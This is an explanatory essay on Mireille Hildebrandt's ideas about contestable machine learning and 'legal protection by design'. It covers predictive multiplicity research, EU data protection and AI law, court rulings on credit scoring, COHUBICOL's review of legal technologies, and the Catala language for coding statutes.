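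In 2016 Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, asked whether an algorithm can be agonistic. Hildebrandt answers that people can design algorithms in agonistic ways, but it is not obvious that an algorithm or its decisions can be agonistic. The contest takes place between people, and she also expects it to help them decide whether to use machine learning at all in a particular case. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019) distinguishes her idea from older views of privacy as concealment, because her idea would limit what others can claim to know about a person.

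Hildebrandt finds further support in purpose limitation, the rule that organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them in incompatible ways. She argues that the rule leads to better research, since nobody can define T and P without a purpose, although it is commonly thought to hamper machine learning. She cites J. van der Lei, a specialist in medical informatics, who wrote in 1991 that people should use data only for the purpose for which they collected them. He was concerned with valid conclusions rather than privacy. The pneumonia model illustrates his concern, because nobody could tell from the records of treated patients how they would have fared without treatment.

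But Hildebrandt goes too far when she concludes that data collected for another purpose are unfit for a proper research design. Developers took the millions of pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection for training image recognition, from websites whose owners had posted them for other reasons. Language models learn from text that people wrote for many different purposes. Developers do need to know how their data came about, and the original purpose is one clue. Hildebrandt's legal argument for purpose limitation is better. The rule comes from the principle that governments may use their powers only as the law allows, and data protection law extends it to companies.

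### How many models fit one person?

Hildebrandt also relies on the mathematician David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem to show the limits of machine learning. According to the theorem, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if two new loan applicants may each repay or default, there are four possible outcomes. Averaged over all four, any method of prediction gets one of the two applicants right. But real lenders do not meet all four outcomes equally often, because people who have paid on time for ten years mostly keep paying. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problem, not that learning fails on problems with a regular structure.

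Research on predictive multiplicity, in which models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, supports her better. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy that gave very different weights to the same facts about a prisoner. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, but for roughly 30% of people, at least one model disagreed with the others. Most of these people were close to the line between low and high risk.

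In medicine the range is wider. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in batches of 50. The models within each batch differed only in the random numbers from which part of their training started. In one batch the models gave conflicting answers for 1.2% of blood cell images, and in another for 50% of breast ultrasound scans. Where larger networks were more accurate, they also disagreed less.

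Such disagreement can give people grounds for a complaint. Suppose that 30 out of 100 equally good models would grant Anna's loan and 70 would refuse it. If her data justify the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they do not, 30 are wrong. A lender that picked one of the 100 at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a general version of this result and argues that it can justify overturning a decision. By contrast, the paper shows that common methods of explaining a model's output reveal at most that the model is wrong about somebody similar.

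These results confirm that several models can fit the same person, but they cover only part of what Hildebrandt means. The 78 Catalan models all used the same kind of information and predicted the same outcome. They all agreed for about 70% of people, but that doesn't prove they were right. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every model in a batch got wrong. Fifty pneumonia models trained on the same hospital records could all have rated asthma as a sign of low risk. Someone had to question the data to expose that mistake, as Hildebrandt's proposal requires.

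One can also argue for removing disagreement instead of protecting it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) presents a procedure that uses fresh data to improve two conflicting models until they nearly agree. It also describes a "contestable model", which comes with data for testing the rival models that challengers propose. Such a model would suit Rip's kind of agonism well. But the procedure reconciles predictions of one agreed outcome, so it cannot settle whether a court should predict arrests or convictions.

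### Who would pay, and who could compel it?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider a decision contestable if the person affected gets enough information to demand that it be revoked. By this standard, the lender would not help Anna by merely keeping alternative models on its own computers, because she would need to know how they classified her.

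Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, because the lender would have to train several models to the same standard, might have to reveal trade secrets, and would have to answer people who send in further evidence. They add that if a lender cannot afford this, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision. They leave open who should provide the evidence, and who should mediate, when the two sides have opposing interests. Hildebrandt suggests that organisations could bring complaints on behalf of individuals, which would spread the cost.

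Freiesleben and colleagues believe that the GDPR arguably gives people a right to such evidence. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, bases her proposal instead on the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which requires accuracy from high-risk systems. She proposes that providers tell deployers, the organisations that use a system, when models give conflicting predictions about an individual. The bank would then learn that Anna's case was doubtful, but she might not find out.

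Singh and Castillo suggest an easier way, in which prisoners don't need to complain. They would give each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, which they describe as a built-in appeal. In a test on people released in 2019, the policy wrongly labelled 27.8% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% for single models of the same type. But it missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17% for the single models and 84.3% for the existing tool.

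This is close to the spirit of agonistic machine learning, but the test used past records, and prisoners did not help to choose T, P or E. The policy also works only because everyone agrees which answer favours the prisoner. Neither answer clearly favours a patient, because a missed disease or an unnecessary operation could harm her.

### When the predictions get better

Some of Hildebrandt's arguments depended on what machines could do in 2019. She wrote that machines only simulate the expertise of the people they learn from, and that success at one task never guarantees success at another. AI systems in 2026 solve problems that no expert had solved, and a single model can handle law, medicine and programming. She was right that no system can train on data from the future, but human experts can't learn from it either.

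Her view of the self does not depend on such limits. *Mimetic Models* (2022) discusses models that imitate a particular person and can act as that person would in new situations, including early attempts to match the diagnoses of specific doctors. Such a model might predict Anna's answers better than her friends could, and Hildebrandt could still say that it captures only a "me". No advance in AI could refute her on this point, and for the same reason the point cannot show that any particular prediction about Anna is wrong. It is a reason to let Anna dispute her profile, but she would need other evidence to support the dispute.

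Hildebrandt's argument about manipulation has lasted best. She holds that manipulation depends on how a system changes people's surroundings, whether or not its inferences are correct. Suppose a lender wrongly rates Anna as high risk and offers her only expensive loans. The higher payments make her more likely to fall behind, and the profile comes true. Hildebrandt quotes Arendt's remark that the trouble with behaviourist theories is "not that they are wrong but that they could become true". More accurate predictions would spare Anna this mistake, but they would also help a company that wants to steer her.

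It is less clear that agonistic machine learning would prevent this. In *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, Delacroix and Veale (2019) share Hildebrandt's concern but doubt that remedies after the fact are enough, because people must first notice what is happening and reflect on it. They mention an Amazon patent for a voice assistant that detects from a woman's voice that she may be ill or upset and offers her a recipe for chicken soup, which leaves her with nothing to appeal against. Delacroix and Veale would rather have designers build systems that people can use in ways nobody planned, and change the performance measure (Mitchell's P) so that success depends partly on how varied those uses are.

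The same difficulty arises with the smoker in Hildebrandt's early work, who gets free cigarettes with her groceries. Anna can ask for a second model because she receives a refusal, but the smoker could ask for one only if she knew that a first model existed.

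## How can technology protect legal rights without replacing law by code?

The smoker cannot contest a profile she does not know about, so the systems around her would have to reveal it. Hildebrandt calls this "legal protection by design", which means building technology so that people can see, test and contest how it steers or judges them. She contrasts it with "legal by design", or building technology that applies or enforces a legal rule automatically. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit is legal by design. If the car also tells the driver which limit it is applying, and lets her override it in an emergency and answer for that later, it gives her some legal protection by design.

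### Rules that nobody can break

Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, compared how law and technology constrain people. She adopted the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A regulative rule governs something people can do anyway, so a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. A constitutive rule determines what counts as the thing it governs, so a couple who skip the registration that the law requires for marriage are not married.

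Technology can leave people free to disregard a norm, or it can make them comply. A smart meter that displays a household's energy use leaves the family free to ignore it, whereas a smart home might block the washing machine for the rest of the day once the family has used too much. Law cannot block an action in this way. It can take away a driver's licence, but she can still start the engine, while a car that detects fatigue could prevent her from driving on.

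Hildebrandt accepted that technology can leave people a choice. For example, designers can make the accelerator harder to press above the speed limit instead of cutting the power. But she warned that this option may not be softer in practice, because people who constantly monitor themselves can end up under stricter discipline than any automatic switch would impose.

She concluded that technology with this kind of force needs the same safeguards as legislation. Its use must have democratic approval, and it must give people the means to contest how it applies to them. She wanted to build protection into the systems that people need to be protected from, and she distinguished this from merely using technology to carry out a written rule, as when an electronic tag stops a suspect from fleeing before trial.

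The 2015 book made this a condition of law's survival. In *Legal Protection by Design*, a later text for COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt quotes the book's demand that designers attend to the "resistability" and contestability of the norms their systems impose. The book also argues that law must sometimes single out a technology to stay neutral between technologies. If cheap sensors weaken a right to privacy that walls and curtains used to secure, a rule about sensors restores protection that no parliament had voted to remove.

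Legal by design and legal protection by design are easy to confuse with techno-regulation, the broader term for any effect of technology on behaviour, intended or not, such as the effects of speed bumps, copy protection and news feeds. Legal by design is techno-regulation that is meant to enforce the law. Legal protection by design adds the two safeguards of 2008, a say for the democratic legislature and access to a court. These safeguards also distinguish it from "ethics by design", which is voluntary. Without a legal duty that binds all competitors, a company that protects its customers at its own expense may lose business to one that does not.

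### Teaching law to engineers

In *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, Hildebrandt (2020) explained the two kinds of design to the people who would have to build them. The book grew out of her course for master's students in Nijmegen, and Oxford University Press made it free to read. She first put a draft online for comment. One student noticed an "and" that should have been an "or", which made the draft require two conditions when the law required only one of them.

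The book first explains what law does, then covers privacy, cybercrime, copyright and liability. Its third part asks whether AI systems should have legal personhood and compares the two kinds of design, and a final chapter covers ethics. The glossary refers readers to the passages that use each term instead of defining it, because Hildebrandt, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, holds that the meaning of a legal concept lies in how lawyers use it.

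Legal rules look familiar to programmers because they attach an effect to a set of conditions. Hildebrandt sets out Article 22 of the GDPR in this form. With some exceptions, it prohibits a decision if the decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. She then shows that every condition needs interpretation. When a bank's model refuses a loan, the "decision" might be the refusal or an earlier step in the model's learning. "Solely" might or might not cover a refusal that an employee approves without understanding it. In her slides for a 2022 lecture, *Typologising Legal Techs*, she accepts that a court can justify its ruling by deducing it from a rule and the facts. But the court cannot use logic alone to choose the rule or settle what the facts amount to in law.

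Her main example of legal by design is the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily alter. This can work well if the payment and the proof of ownership are both on the blockchain. It works less well for an employee who has agreed to drive a truck from A to B within a reasonable time. The program needs outside data on whether she succeeded, and someone has to define "reasonable" before the trip. A court would decide afterwards, when it could take into account any snow or accident on the way.

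The program will also carry out an agreement that a court would not uphold, for instance if one party could not read the code and had been promised something else. It may be impossible to reverse the payment or trace the other party. Hildebrandt therefore considers "legal by design" a misnomer, since the code enforces one reading of the law, which may be wrong. She accepts that such programs can help people comply, as long as courts can correct the results.

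She also counts predictions of court judgments as legal by design when someone uses them to make decisions. Unlike a smart contract, which at least fixes an interpretation of the rule, a bare prediction contains no argument about the rule.

### A benefit refused by software

Imagine a law that pays a supplement to parents who do not share a household with another adult. The developers at the benefits agency need a test that a computer can run, so their program refuses anyone whose address has a second adult on the population register. When Nadia's brother registers at her address for six weeks while he waits for a flat, the program stops her supplement. He buys his own food and pays none of the rent, so a court might well find that they do not share a household. The program also keeps paying a father whose partner lives with him but is registered elsewhere.

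The 2008 article helps to explain Nadia's position. Her entitlement comes from the statute, so the program cannot take it away. But the program can stop her payments, and her rent is due before any judge will look at the case.

Under legal protection by design, the agency would prepare for disputes like Nadia's when it built the system. Its letter to her would state which record led to the refusal, how the program had interpreted "household" and which provision the agency relied on. If she had evidence that the program has no field for, she could send it to an official with the power to overrule the program, and appeal to a court if that failed. Researchers could run the program on invented families to see how often it mistakes lodgers for partners. The agency might also keep paying until an official had looked at the case. Hildebrandt herself is less specific. She calls for systems that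 people can test and for default settings with procedural checks, and she mentions open-source software as one means.

Hildebrandt distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. The agency refused Nadia because the register lists another adult at her address. That explanation is true and complete, but the refusal may still be unlawful, because a justification would have to show that the law allows it. Hildebrandt values explanations because they help people challenge the justification. They help less against private companies, which can often justify a refusal by citing their freedom to choose whom they deal with, as long as they do not discriminate.

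As in the British Post Office scandal, access to a court did not protect the victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Radboud University's interview with Hildebrandt also mentions. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many of them went to court. But until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs had to repay the whole benefit. That rule was as rigid as a computer program, and if parents had contested the decisions of an automated system, the same judges would have applied it.

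### What European law now requires

Hildebrandt treats several duties in the GDPR as legal protection by design that is already in force. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. The measures required depend partly on cost and the state of the art, but greater risks call for stronger measures. Article 35 requires an assessment before any high-risk processing. She points out that the assessment must cover risks to everyone, including people whose data the organisation does not hold.

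Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people, without being asked, about automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 restricts. They must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 also lets people request this information. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Nadia cannot count on these rights, because a national law may authorise the agency's automatic refusals. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not list them.

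Under Article 80, Nadia could ask a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf. The article also lets EU countries allow such organisations to act without anyone's instruction. This could help the smoker, because an organisation that discovered the tobacco company's profiling could complain even if none of the people profiled knew about it.

The EU Court of Justice has strengthened these rights in two cases about credit scores. One of Hildebrandt's objections to the 1995 rule was that it didn't cover a decision if a human carried out a routine step in it. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody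 invokes it.

The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a mathematical formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Anna, the loan applicant, might learn that she would have got the loan if she lived in another postal district. The ruling does not settle whether her lender is justified in judging people by their postal district.

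Hildebrandt also saw legal protection by design in the draft of the EU's AI Act, such as in its requirements for human oversight and logs. The final law of 2024 added a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before they first use a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score creditworthiness, must describe who will be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. Systems that assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk, but an agency that uses one need not consult claimants, which falls short of the participation Hildebrandt wants.

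The Act also leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, so it would not cover the program that refused Nadia. The GDPR would cover it, because Article 22 applies to "automated processing, including profiling", and Hildebrandt takes the comma to mean that programs that do no profiling are included.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both laws in a package called the digital omnibus. It proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules for uses such as credit and benefits from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarifying that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Another change would let organisations refuse data requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than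 data protection. This last change could do the most damage to Hildebrandt's scheme, because people who ask why software refused them are often collecting evidence for a dispute, and a company could call that an abuse.

### Checking what legal software can do

Lawyers face a similar problem when they buy software. In the Radboud interview, Hildebrandt complains that law firms and public bodies buy it without knowing enough to check its makers' promises. Vendors invoke trade secrets, and their terms often leave the risk with the buyer.

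COHUBICOL responded with an online tool, the *Typology of Legal Technologies* (Diver, McBride and colleagues, 2022), which examines 30 applications, research papers and datasets. Each entry lists the developers' claims, compares them with publicly available evidence, and considers how using the system might change legal outcomes. The team deliberately put this before questions of bias or explainability, because users first need to know what a system can do.

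COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS* reviews an academic program that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. The program learns which words and phrases were associated with violations in earlier cases. It predicts the outcome of a new case from the document in which the court informs the government of the complaint, and its website compares the predictions with the actual judgments. The reviewers found that the program uses only the applicant's side of the story. Most applications never reach the stage at which the court writes such a document, so the program cannot predict their outcomes. Its makers wrote that it learns from its mistakes every month, and the reviewers replied that more data may improve the predictions but will not necessarily do so.

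This was an easy case, since the makers had published their methods and opposed using such programs to decide cases. One of them, Masha Medvedeva, also worked on the Typology. Her doctoral research suggests that other systems would do worse. According to COHUBICOL's *Medvedeva defends her PhD on Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decision* (2022), she found that most systems that supposedly forecast judgments cannot do so. A program can easily seem to forecast if it is given the text of a finished judgment, because the judges wrote that text after reaching their decision.

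The team does not update the Typology, and its entries predate ChatGPT. Its assessments of what the software could do are therefore mostly of historical interest, but a law firm can still ask a chatbot seller the same questions. In *Caselaw revisited*, COHUBICOL later used the method on a Dutch service for tracking case law.

The project also founded the *Journal of Cross-Disciplinary Research in Computational Law*. When a lawyer publishes an article there, a computer scientist replies and the lawyer responds, and vice versa. Radboud University's *Results of ERC Advanced grant project COHUBICOL of Prof. Mireille Hildebrandt published* announced a special issue with eight position papers, including one by Denis Merigoux, who builds the kind of tool that Hildebrandt distrusts.

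### Two replies from people who build or study code

Laurence Diver, a legal scholar who later joined COHUBICOL, agreed with Hildebrandt's aims but found little guidance in her work on how to achieve them. In *Law as a User*, Diver (2018) observed that she refers "only in passing" to the design of affordances. He suggested that lawyers see the law as a user of technology, which depends on designers' choices like any other user. He also adopted a more detailed vocabulary from the sociologists Jenny Davis and James Chouinard, in which an object can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. Nadia's online form might demand a registered address, discourage an appeal by hiding the link and refuse any evidence that is not a number, and a designer can fix each of these separately.

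In his later work on what he calls digisprudence, Diver proposed his own criteria for code that governs people. It should let them see where it came from, what it is for and how it works, and it should leave room for choice, delay, oversight and challenge. Delay may be the most useful of these to Nadia, because she would keep her supplement while someone checked her case. The criteria are much easier to build from than "contestability" alone, but they don't specify how long the agency should keep paying people who turn out not to qualify.

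Merigoux and his colleagues disagree with Hildebrandt more directly. In their 2021 paper on Catala, a programming language for statutes, they argue that some laws leave little room for interpretation and describe a calculation, which prose expresses poorly. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together and write the code for each provision next to its text. Catala follows the structure of statutes, which state a general rule and then its exceptions. When the team translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found an error in the official implementation.

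Hildebrandt argues in her slides that settling questions of interpretation in advance makes law less adaptable and harder to contest. This is a good objection to coding a word like "household". It is weaker against using Catala for calculations, because agencies already compute benefits with software, often in programs that no claimant's lawyer could read. Code written alongside the statute is easier to check, so for calculations Catala comes close to legal protection by design.

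In the interview that Baijens presented, Hildebrandt asks three questions about an innovation: which problems it solves, which it leaves unsolved and which it creates, and for whom. These questions help to separate the two uses. Catala solves a problem for agencies that must keep their software in line with changing statutes, and for families who would otherwise get the wrong amount. It does not solve Nadia's problem, because she disputes the meaning of a word, not a sum. It could even create a new problem for her if officials became less willing to overrule a program they knew followed the statute line by line.
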